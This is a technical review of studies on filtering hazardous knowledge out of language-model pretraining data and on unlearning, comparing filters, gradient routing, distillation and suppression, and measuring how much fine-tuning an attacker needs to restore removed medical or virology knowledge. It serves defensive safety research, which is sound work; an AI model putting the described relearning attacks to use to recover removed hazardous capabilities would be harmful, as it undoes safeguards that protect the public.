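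Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones. This reduces the prediction errors on those stories, so the rest of the network learns less from them. A comparison method supports this explanation. It used two modules, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else, with only one active at a time. The forest module could not help with unlabelled forest stories, so the general module learned about forests too. Deleting the forest module therefore removed nothing unless every story had a label.

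The team also tried gradient routing on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 words and word pieces such as "virus" and "genome" as labels. Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers. The team then repaired the model with a short period of training on web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. After this, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology. The effect was selective but small, and the experiment had no filtered model for comparison.

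### Training a new model on an unlearned model's output

Unlearning is attractive because a developer needs to label only a few examples of the target domain, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token, instead of predicting the token that actually comes next.

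Researchers first trained one model on all the text and another on only the harmless text, which is equivalent to perfect filtering. They then trained the first model to imitate the second. It learned to behave like the filtered model, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored the unwanted knowledge because that knowledge was still in its weights.

A student model that starts with random weights has no such hidden ability, so the team applied unlearning to the full model and distilled the result into a new one. They tried to remove Korean but keep English in a 100-million-parameter model, and to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction in a 300-million-parameter model. One unlearning method cut the second model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%. The distilled models behaved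 like the unlearned ones but could not relearn the removed skills as quickly.

To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student as a damaged copy of the teacher:

student weight = (1 − α) × teacher weight + α × β × random noise

β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the teacher's weights to replace. A larger α requires more retraining but makes the student more resistant to relearning. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as the perfectly filtered model did. Producing it took 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train that filtered model, and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The tests used a fairly demanding attack, which ran for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and the team counted the result that was best for the attacker.

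The saving applies to a developer who already has a finished model, because the method starts from one. A developer who has not begun pretraining would have to pay for both the original model and the distillation, so filtering would be cheaper.

This experiment suggests a way around the problem of missed text, although it did not hide any labels from the filter. The student's training text included plenty of Korean, but the student learned little Korean because it was copying the predictions of a teacher that no longer predicted Korean well. An unlabelled document therefore does little harm as long as the teacher cannot predict it well. However, unlearning from a few examples may leave the teacher with knowledge that those examples did not cover, which the student would then learn. Korean is an easy test of this, since any sample of Korean text closely resembles the rest.

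The method was less successful on a more realistic task. It made unlearning on WMDP more resistant to fine-tuning in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, but lowered MMLU from 55% to 49%, even with α at only 0.25. At 0.6, a value that worked in the small experiments, MMLU dropped to 25%, which is chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little retraining, since they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma had seen in pretraining. There was no filtered version of Gemma to compare against.

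### Spanish stories that a filter misses

The most direct measurement of missed text comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target domain and treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as target changes only the reserved weights.
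- For text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The earlier version of gradient routing interfered with learning elsewhere in the network and still let target text change some weights outside the chosen region. SGTM avoids both problems by directly blocking the changes to the weights.

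The team trained a model with 64 million parameters on 466 million tokens of English children's stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories in Spanish. Spanish was the target domain, and the team hid the labels on a known share of the Spanish text. The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, which means it had begun to learn the language. With SGTM, the loss dropped much more slowly as the share of unlabelled Spanish rose.

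To put a number on this, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the Spanish loss of a given SGTM model, and define

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage was therefore about 0.007 (965,000 / 144 million). A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses has its full effect.

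A filter would have to catch 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens to let through only 965,000, whereas SGTM achieved the same result with 80% of them labeled. A filter that caught 99% would let through about 7.2 million tokens, more than seven times as many.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but its English was only about as good as the 99%-filter model's was 80% of the way through training. When the team varied the classifier's false positives as well as its misses, SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering in most cases. It removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the classifier missed any, and the difference was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

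The team also found some direct evidence of absorption. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger changes in the reserved weights, relative to their size, than English text did. But the Spanish text also changed the other weights considerably, so the size of the changes doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in those weights.

### Biology articles in Wikipedia

The missing labels in the Spanish experiment were artificial. For a more natural test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They used an existing Wikipedia classifier to label each article with only its most likely topic. Articles on other topics can still contain biology, so some biology text was bound to go unnoticed.

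The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles in medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered baseline, so they trained more on the remaining subjects than the baseline did.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the team converted them into compute:

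compute penalty = 1 − (compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss / compute the baseline used)

A penalty of 95% means the model predicts the test articles only as well as a baseline trained with 5% of the compute. The goal is a high penalty on biology articles and a low penalty on all others.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
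| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The strict filter gained one percentage point on biology but lost 60 points on the neighbouring subjects. This measures damage to the closest retained domain much more clearly than *Deep Ignorance* could with its few hundred biology questions. The negative penalties show the benefit of the extra training on general subjects. SGTM slowed general learning by 5%, or 6% according to another passage of the same work.

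Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the best trade-off, because at any given loss on retained subjects it has a higher loss on biology than either filter. But a developer who cared about medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which did far less damage to the neighbouring subjects. The gap between the 95% and 99% penalties on biology is also uncertain, because the team estimated the penalties from a curve fitted to baselines of four sizes. The smallest baseline used about 2% of the compute of the largest, so the 99% penalty had to be extrapolated.

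The weak filter's result is rather encouraging for filtering. The filter missed any biology in articles on other topics, yet the model still did far worse than the baseline on biology. The team acknowledges that these results might make filtering look practical, but argues that loss is only a proxy for ability and that frontier models could learn from very few missed examples.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The model with the weak filter needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the baseline's loss, and the models with the strict filter and SGTM needed 92 million. A model that had undergone RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, needed only 13 million. The corpus held about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models needed well over half as much as the filters had removed. This slow relearning is consistent with the loss results, though Rosati and colleagues showed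 that slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is missing.

### From hidden labels to real mistakes

Missed text mattered much more for Spanish than for biology, probably in part because of how the subjects differ. Every Spanish story teaches words and grammar that the others use, so a model can learn a decent amount of Spanish from a few million tokens, whereas a paper on one virus teaches much less about another. As more text is missed, filtering may therefore fail more gradually for facts than for a language. But a single missed paper could contain the one method an attacker needs, and that would barely affect an average over thousands of test articles.

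The target text whose labels were hidden was also chosen at random. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, because they tend to miss text unlike their training examples. A filter that misses 1% of documents at random leaves a little text on every topic, but if the missed documents are all forum posts, nearly all the text on one topic may remain. Systematic mistakes could also weaken gradient routing, because absorption works only if the unlabelled text resembles the labelled text.

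A follow-up study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), used more realistic data but still hid labels at random. The researchers gave each target domain its own small removable module, a method they call GRAM. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language. When they hid half the labels, GRAM removed much more of the target knowledge than filtering did. They list non-random labeling errors as a question for future work.

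All these comparisons except the arithmetic and Gemma tests rely on loss, which partly reflects general skill at predicting text. In another GRAM experiment, general skill was enough for a filtered model that had never seen stories about deadlines to predict them as well as the unfiltered baseline did 65% of the way through training, because those stories use mostly the same words as other stories. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, cautions that the evaluations do not cover real tasks and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate them cleanly.

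### Does missed text matter more in larger models?

There are good reasons to expect larger models to learn more from the hazardous text that a filter misses. They usually train on more text, including more of what the filter misses, and learn more from each example.

Shilov and colleagues argue that filters must become more accurate as models grow. They infer this, without having measured it, from a data-poisoning experiment in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because someone who poisons a corpus can plant the same pattern in every document, whereas the hazardous documents that a filter misses are likely to contain different facts.

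SGTM, by contrast, seemed to work better in larger models. Its leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although even the largest of these is tiny.

Roland and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using virology text with complete labels. Larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered baselines on virology, measured in compute, and fine-tuning on virology closed less of the gap. But they still predicted virology text better than smaller filtered models did. The filter would therefore seem more effective at larger scales to a developer comparing each model with its baseline, even though the larger filtered models would be more useful to an attacker, who cares only about what a model can do.

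That experiment shows what happens when a filter misses no labelled target text. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. That question concerns the text a filter does miss, and answering it would take filtered models of several sizes, each trained with the same known share of missed text. The SGTM team presumably trained small models of this kind to calculate leakage at each size, but their published comparison across sizes covers only SGTM.

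## Removing medical knowledge by document and by token

The experiments with hidden labels did not settle whether the text that filters miss matters more as models grow. Rathi and Radford came closer to an answer by running the same imperfect classifiers over the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some medical text reached every filtered model, but filtering reduced medical knowledge more in the larger models, relative to unfiltered baselines of the same size. Rathi and Radford also found that removing single tokens preserved more biology knowledge than removing whole documents.

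### Medicine out, biology in

The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge and biology as the related, harmless subject that the models were supposed to keep. Medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary, as weapons research and ordinary biology do, so the pairing tests whether a filter can separate two subjects that have no clear boundary between them.

Rathi and Radford defined medical knowledge as what would be useful in a clinic. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, immunology and virology as medicine, but excluded non-medical genetics and biochemistry, epidemiology and psychology. Many biologists would consider immunology and virology part of biology, so a small loss in biology after filtering partly reflects this definition.

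The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational content. Rathi and Radford first tried ordinary FineWeb, but even models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on it without filtering did badly on medical tests. They trained models of six sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The largest model was therefore trained on about 36 billion tokens.

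At each size, the researchers trained an unfiltered baseline, a model with document filtering, and two models with token filtering, one by loss masking and one by removal. If the filter flags "catheter" in "the surgeon inserted the catheter slowly", the model can still use that word to predict "slowly" under masking, but with removal it sees only a placeholder.

### Labelling text word by word

Medical facts often appear in passing on pages about something else, and models can learn from such fragments. In 2019, Radford saw that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. In FineWeb-Edu, the final token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents. The document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore removed about as much non-medical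 text as medical text, and it left medical sentences in the pages it kept.

Text labelled word by word is harder to find than labelled documents, so Rathi and Radford made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Many of these features each respond to a single recognisable subject. The autoencoder they used came with Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and has about 16,000 features at the layer they chose. The labelling had three steps.

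1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, the researchers had 600 left. These ranged from general references to health to research data on a single drug.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features were unusually active on it, at four standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because the broad ones also respond to biochemistry.
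3. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and kept spreading until nothing changed. In this way the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, rather than "catheter" alone.

Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels contain visible mistakes.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines a language model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term depends on the words on both sides. Half of the text used to pretrain those two models came from PubMed. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.894 on FineWeb-Edu pages, compared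 with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, the larger general-purpose model that EleutherAI had used in its filter. The document classifier, built on the same network, scored 0.941 on an easier task.

In this study, better classifiers made better filters. Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each version of their token classifier, always removing 20% of tokens, and the versions with higher scores separated medicine from other subjects more cleanly. In contrast, Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier produced a poor filter. The most likely reason for the difference is that Rathi and Radford scored their classifiers on pages from the corpus they would filter, rather than on synthetic documents.

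Word-by-word labelling takes more compute than EleutherAI's two-stage filter because the classifier has to process every document. Labelling would use several per cent of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and a smaller share for larger models, based on the usual estimate of two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it.

The classifier also selects tokens about medicine, which are not always the ones that contribute most to a model's medical knowledge. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training text, and tests it on biosecurity. Its developers trained EleutherAI's strongly filtered model further on 130 million tokens, mostly papers from the WMDP corpus, and estimated how much each token had helped on the robust subset of WMDP-Bio. Retraining without the most helpful tenth of tokens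 raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. A tenth picked by a topic classifier would be a more useful comparison, because a random tenth is a weak baseline.

### Less biology lost for the same medicine

For the main comparison, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with each filter set at many thresholds, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They then measured loss on medical papers from PubMed and on biology papers from bioRxiv, where biologists post work before publication. For any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones. This held across the whole range of thresholds.

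The test texts may have slightly favoured token filtering. The researchers removed unrelated tokens from them with the same feature-based method that had labelled the classifier's training data. If this removed medical words from the biology papers, the biology loss leaves out the words that a token filter deletes from biology text, even though a biologist reading about a virus would want the model to know them. Document filtering doesn't benefit in the same way, because it also removes ordinary biology, which the loss still measures.

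### Exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss on papers also overstates how well token filtering works, because the method directly changes how the model is trained to predict medical words. They therefore gave their largest models exams, after training them on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions from reading-comprehension, school-science and common-sense tests. Smaller models did too badly on the exams, even without filtering, for any effect to show.

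Rathi and Radford tested the models on MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams), MedQA-USMLE (from the US medical licensing exam), and six medical subjects from MMLU. They plot the scores but don't give exact numbers. All the filtered models scored around chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and well below the baseline on the MMLU subjects. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and the MMLU subjects. Models without the extra training showed the same pattern on a cloze version of the exams.

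The filtered models roughly matched the baseline on the retained subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered MMLU biology scores, but they were not noticeably lower than with document filtering. It had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. As in *Deep Ignorance*, MMLU has too few biology questions to rule out a loss of a few points.

The damage was easier to see when the models answered in their own words. The researchers trained the models to chat, then asked them common health questions from HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was fluent, relevant and factually correct. According to the main text, answers after token filtering were four times less coherent and relevant than the baseline's and ten times less correct, but the figure caption gives three times and "up to" 20 times.

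The "up to" may mean that 20 applies only to the worse of the two token filters, but that doesn't explain the change from four to three. When few answers are right, small differences also change these ratios a lot. If the baseline were correct 40% of the time, a filtered model would be ten times worse at 4% and 20 times worse at 2%, a difference of two answers in a hundred. It is safer to conclude only that token-filtered models rarely gave a correct answer. The grading was also lenient, because the judge was instructed to count a true statement as correct even if it didn't answer the question.

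The printed examples show the effect of filtering more clearly than the ratios do. When asked how adults get botulism, the baseline model described food contaminated with the bacterium that causes it. The document-filtered model also described contaminated food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with removal described it as a kind of enlarged cell. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started discussing the temperature of the weather. They did about as well as the baseline on general, non-medical instructions.

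A document-filtered model keeps a rough idea of what a disease is, while a token-filtered model can lose even that. Developers want this deeper loss for subjects nobody should be asking about, but it would be a serious problem in medicine. A filter aimed at weapons would have to avoid causing a similar loss in related health advice.

### Where the factor of 7,000 comes from

The study's best-known result is that token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. This measure of slowdown resembles the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used for Wikipedia, and Rathi and Radford also trace it to *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025).

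1. Train unfiltered models of every size and plot their medical loss against their training compute, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Join the points with straight lines.
2. Take a filtered model and look up its medical loss.
3. Find the compute at which the line for unfiltered models reaches that same loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by the figure from step 3:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

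(The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down, which would give 1/7,000.)

At six operations per parameter per token, the compute for the largest model was roughly

6 × 1.816 billion parameters × 36.3 billion tokens ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations

Dividing by the reported slowdowns gives the matching points. The last two rows below translate them into model sizes, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

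| | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters | about 30 | over 7,000 |
| Compute of the matching unfiltered model | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Size of that model | about 330 million parameters | about 22 million parameters |
| Nearest baselines trained | 224 million and 521 million | 61 million, with none below it |

The matching point for document filtering lies between two baselines, so the figure of 30 is based on measurements. The matching point for token removal lies below the smallest baseline, which used about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, eight times as many, so Rathi and Radford must have extended the line beyond its last measured point. (They also trained a network with 13 million parameters, but they mention using it only as a classifier.) For the largest model, any slowdown above about 890 requires extending the line in this way.

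The figure could be too high or too low, depending on how the line bends among very small models. But the measurements do imply that the model trained with token removal predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with a thirtieth of its parameters.

A slowdown of 30 from document filtering means that an unfiltered model needs 3.3% of the compute to match the filtered one. This penalty of about 97% is close to those of the two Wikipedia filters on biology, although this model has seven times as many parameters.

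### A growing slowdown in models that still improve

Both kinds of filtering became more effective with model size, in that the slowdown grew, but this does not mean that larger filtered models knew less medicine than smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues cite the result as the most relevant earlier evidence on how filtering scales.

Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, and Rathi and Radford found that on medical text it falls more slowly for filtered models. If the exponent is *b* for unfiltered models and a smaller number *f* for filtered ones, the slowdown grows in proportion to

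compute^(1 − *f*/*b*)

If *b* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.05, 100 times the compute lowers the unfiltered model's medical loss by 37% and the filtered model's by 21%. Both models improve, but the slowdown grows tenfold. Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern with virology.

The trend covers only models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI's models, though small by commercial standards, each took about 80 times as much compute as the largest of these. They also read about 80 tokens per parameter, rather than 20, which gave them more chances to learn from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses, with very capable models learning a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through or from examples in a prompt, and they call for experiments beyond seven billion parameters. Filtering did not weaken as models grew within the range they tested,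 which counts against the simplest worry, that a fixed rate of classifier error makes filtering steadily less effective at larger scales.

### From loss to usable ability

A slowdown of 7,000 is more than 200 times as large as one of 30, but the exam results differ far less. On MedMCQA, both kinds of filtering brought the model to around chance. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one of about 330 million parameters in medical loss, and unfiltered models of that size were already too weak for the exams. Once a model scores around chance, a further slowdown doesn't lower its score.

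How much a slowdown limits a model depends on how capable the matching unfiltered model is, so the difference between document filtering and token removal could matter a great deal for stronger models. Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 10²⁶ operations and the two slowdowns carry over unchanged, which nobody has tested. Document filtering would leave it with the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 100 times the compute behind EleutherAI's baseline. Such a model could know a lot of medicine. Token removal would leave it with the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations, less than half the compute of that baseline.

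Loss may also overstate the effect of token filtering in particular. A model that is never trained to predict the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability everywhere, even in a sentence it can interpret correctly. Its loss on medical papers will therefore be high, whatever else it has learned.

Shilov and colleagues met a similar problem after deleting part of their networks. Before measuring most of their losses, they fitted a correction that raised or lowered the overall probability of each word in the vocabulary, so that a merely suppressed word would not look like missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford do not describe such a correction. Applying one to their token-filtered models would take little compute and would show how much of the slowdown remains. It probably would not remove all of the slowdown, given the exam results and the nonsense about botulism.

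### Retraining on medical papers

A high loss on medical text can overstate how much medical knowledge a model has lost. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, the unlearning method used as a comparison in several of these experiments, to unfiltered models. It raised their medical loss to 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with token removal and close to the loss of about 11.5 expected from guessing at random among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A couple of steps of fine-tuning on medical papers then undid most of the increase, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

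The researchers counted how much PubMed text each model needed to get back to the baseline's loss, using whichever learning rate worked fastest for the attacker. At 1.8 billion parameters, compared with RMU:

- document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens
- loss masking required three times as many
- token removal required 13 times as many.

The claim in the paper's introduction that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning therefore applies only to token removal. Document filtering had only a slight advantage over unlearning. The advantage was much larger in the Wikipedia experiment, where the weak filter required more than six times as many tokens as RMU. The two studies used different subjects, fine-tuning mixtures and model sizes, and either ratio could change with RMU's settings.

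Vocabulary may again explain part of token removal's lead. A word that the filter nearly always replaces with a placeholder is almost new to the model, so fine-tuning has to teach the word before it can teach facts about it. This is a real obstacle for an attacker, but they could probably overcome it quickly.

Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining compute. Scale favored filtering only relative to RMU, for which this share fell faster. The absolute amounts are also small. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later reran both filters and brought a billion-parameter model back to its baseline's loss with about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering, roughly the lengths of one and two novels.

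### Teaching filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested the objection that a model must know a subject to decline questions about it. They first trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to check whether filtered models could still tell medical tokens from others. The filtered models were only slightly worse at this than the baseline, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

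They then fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and to answer requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The results on held-out questions differed sharply between the filters.

| Model | Health questions | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused twice as often as the baseline | No notable rise in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the baseline | No notable rise in refusals |
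| Document filtering | Refused only slightly more often than it refused ordinary requests | Refused many |

These results come from three repeats with different random seeds. When the researchers trained the models to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence, token removal again performed much better, and the document-filtered models refused fewer ordinary requests than before.

Rathi and Radford think that refusal became easier after token removal because the model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. This would also explain why their small filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out a whole field could therefore teach the model to refuse everything in it, but would struggle to teach it to answer questions on one part and refuse those on another.

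It is less clear why document filtering did so badly. A document-filtered model was still trained on scattered medical sentences in the documents that remained, so medical words are only partly unfamiliar to it, and it may have learned to refuse based on some other cue.

It is hard to predict from this result how large the benefit would be in commercial models. If token removal doubled the baseline's refusal rate, the baseline can't have refused more than half of the health questions, so its refusal training was weak. More thorough training might bring both models close to 100% refusal. Health questions are also easy to recognize by their vocabulary. A dangerous request phrased in ordinary biology terms would contain few of the words that the filter had removed, so the model would have more trouble recognizing it.

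### When the labels are wrong

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, the researchers made them worse by flipping a random share *r* of the classifier's decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. The new error rate is

1 − 0.89 × (1 − *r*) − 0.11 × *r*

Flipping a tenth of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Filtering lost effectiveness fastest when the labels were good, and further errors did progressively less harm. The Spanish stories showed a similar pattern.

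Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. A filter that removes 99% of medical text and half of everything else wastes a lot of data, but a large enough model could still learn the other subjects from what is left. The researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at successively lower thresholds. As the models grew, they moved towards high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. However, the more aggressive filters also made them worse at everything for a given amount of compute.

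However, that experiment lowered the threshold only for the best classifier. A poor classifier may score some hazardous passages so close to zero that no usable threshold will catch them. Lowering the threshold also requires the developer to have spare text and compute.

Coarse labels were less of a problem than wrong ones. Sparse autoencoders may have no features for an obscure weapons topic, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and applied each label to every token inside. Token classifiers trained this way made only slightly worse filters, although the gap widened as the models grew. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on the output of a weak one became more accurate than its teacher, while document classifiers ended up less accurate than theirs.

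Starting the filter late also lets target text through. In runs with loss masking, delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filtered only the final, high-quality data would therefore lose most of the benefit.

Rathi and Radford argue that, because early training is important, a developer could affordably add dual-use material back later to make a version with full knowledge for trusted users, while the same step would remain expensive for an attacker. The claim about attackers is hard to believe for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights and the right papers can run the same training.

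## Adding suppression to filtering: the DETER experiment

The value of filtering for open models depends on how much fine-tuning it takes to undo. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, measured this for document and token filtering, then tried to increase it with a method they call DETER. They used some of the removed documents to train the model not to predict medical text. In a billion-parameter model, DETER multiplied the fine-tuning needed to undo the filter by about 20. But undoing filtering alone took so little fine-tuning that 20 times as much was still a small obstacle.

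### Rerunning the two filters

The experiment uses the same target domain (medicine), corpus and ratio of training tokens to parameters as Rathi and Radford. The models have 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi trained their own simple document classifier on 50,000 pages labelled by Qwen3-30B, an open language model.

The DETER experiment used a filter threshold chosen to miss very few medical documents. The filter removed 20% of the corpus, and on held-out pages it caught 99% of the medical documents. As a result, precision was low, and 55% of the documents it removed were not medical. The threshold with the best F1 would have missed 15% of the medical documents. The token filter, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, hid 15% of all tokens, or 20% for the largest model.

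The table gives each filtered model's loss minus that of an unfiltered baseline of the same size. The last three columns show the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, with no answer options listed.

| Model size and filter | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, document | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million, token | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
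| 224 million, document | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million, token | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million, document | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million, token | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion, document | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1.03 billion, token | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

A rise of *x* in this loss divides the typical probability of each answer token by *e* to the power *x*. In the largest model, document filtering made the tokens of correct answers about 3.6 times less probable in medicine and about 1.6 times less probable in biology. Token filtering made them about 21 times less probable in medicine and about 2.7 times less probable in biology.

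General loss barely changed, but the web-text column is a lenient test because Glarou and Jaggi drew its documents from those their classifier would keep. It therefore can't measure any harm from removing harmless documents that the classifier mislabeled as medical. The filtered models also trained on more of the kind of text that passes the filter than the baseline did, which probably explains their slightly lower loss. Document filtering also hardly affected results on the general MMLU questions, which is better evidence that general knowledge survived because those questions don't depend on the classifier.

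Filtering made the models worse at biology. Rathi and Radford had seen no noticeable drop in biology exam scores after document filtering, but their measure was less sensitive, and Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to remove more text. On scientific papers, the damage was not concentrated on medicine. In the smallest model, document filtering raised the loss on biology papers 1.29 times as much as the loss on medical papers.

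Token filtering raised the loss on both biology and medicine questions more than document filtering did, but at the largest size the rise for biology was about a third of the rise for medicine under either filter. This does not overturn Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less collateral damage, because they compared the filters across many thresholds. Glarou and Jaggi chose the token filter's rate to match the general loss of their suppressed models, not to compare it with document filtering.

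They also pretrained each model only once. The small differences in general loss could therefore be noise, but the large rises on medical questions appear at all four sizes.

### One step in fifty against medicine

A suppression step is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed, so it makes the actual next token less probable. This is called gradient ascent. Leaving out the optimiser's adjustments, the two steps are

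ordinary: weights ← weights − η × gradient of the loss on kept text

suppression: weights ← weights + *c* × η × gradient of the loss on removed medical text

where η is the learning rate and *c* sets the strength of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones, starting at the beginning of pretraining. They set *c* to 5, or to 3 in the largest model. This adds about 2% to the compute.

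The suppression steps used only the 5% of the corpus that the classifier scored highest. At that stricter threshold, 94% of the selected documents were medical, but they included only about half of all medical documents. Precision matters more for suppression than for filtering, because wrongly filtering out a biology page only removes it from the training data, while wrongly suppressing it trains the model to predict such pages badly.

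The optimiser needs separate records for the two kinds of step. The researchers used AdamW and Muon, which keep running averages of past gradients and use them to smooth or scale each new step. With a shared record, the push away from medicine would carry over into the ordinary steps that follow. In a test on models with 224 million parameters, loss on biology papers rose by 54.1 with a shared record and by 2.0 with separate records, while general loss was the same. The model with the shared record also needed less fine-tuning to relearn medicine.

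Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned every model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted held-out PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered baseline did. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this level fastest. They also tested the unlearning method RMU by applying it to the finished document-filtered models. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match the baseline.

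| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
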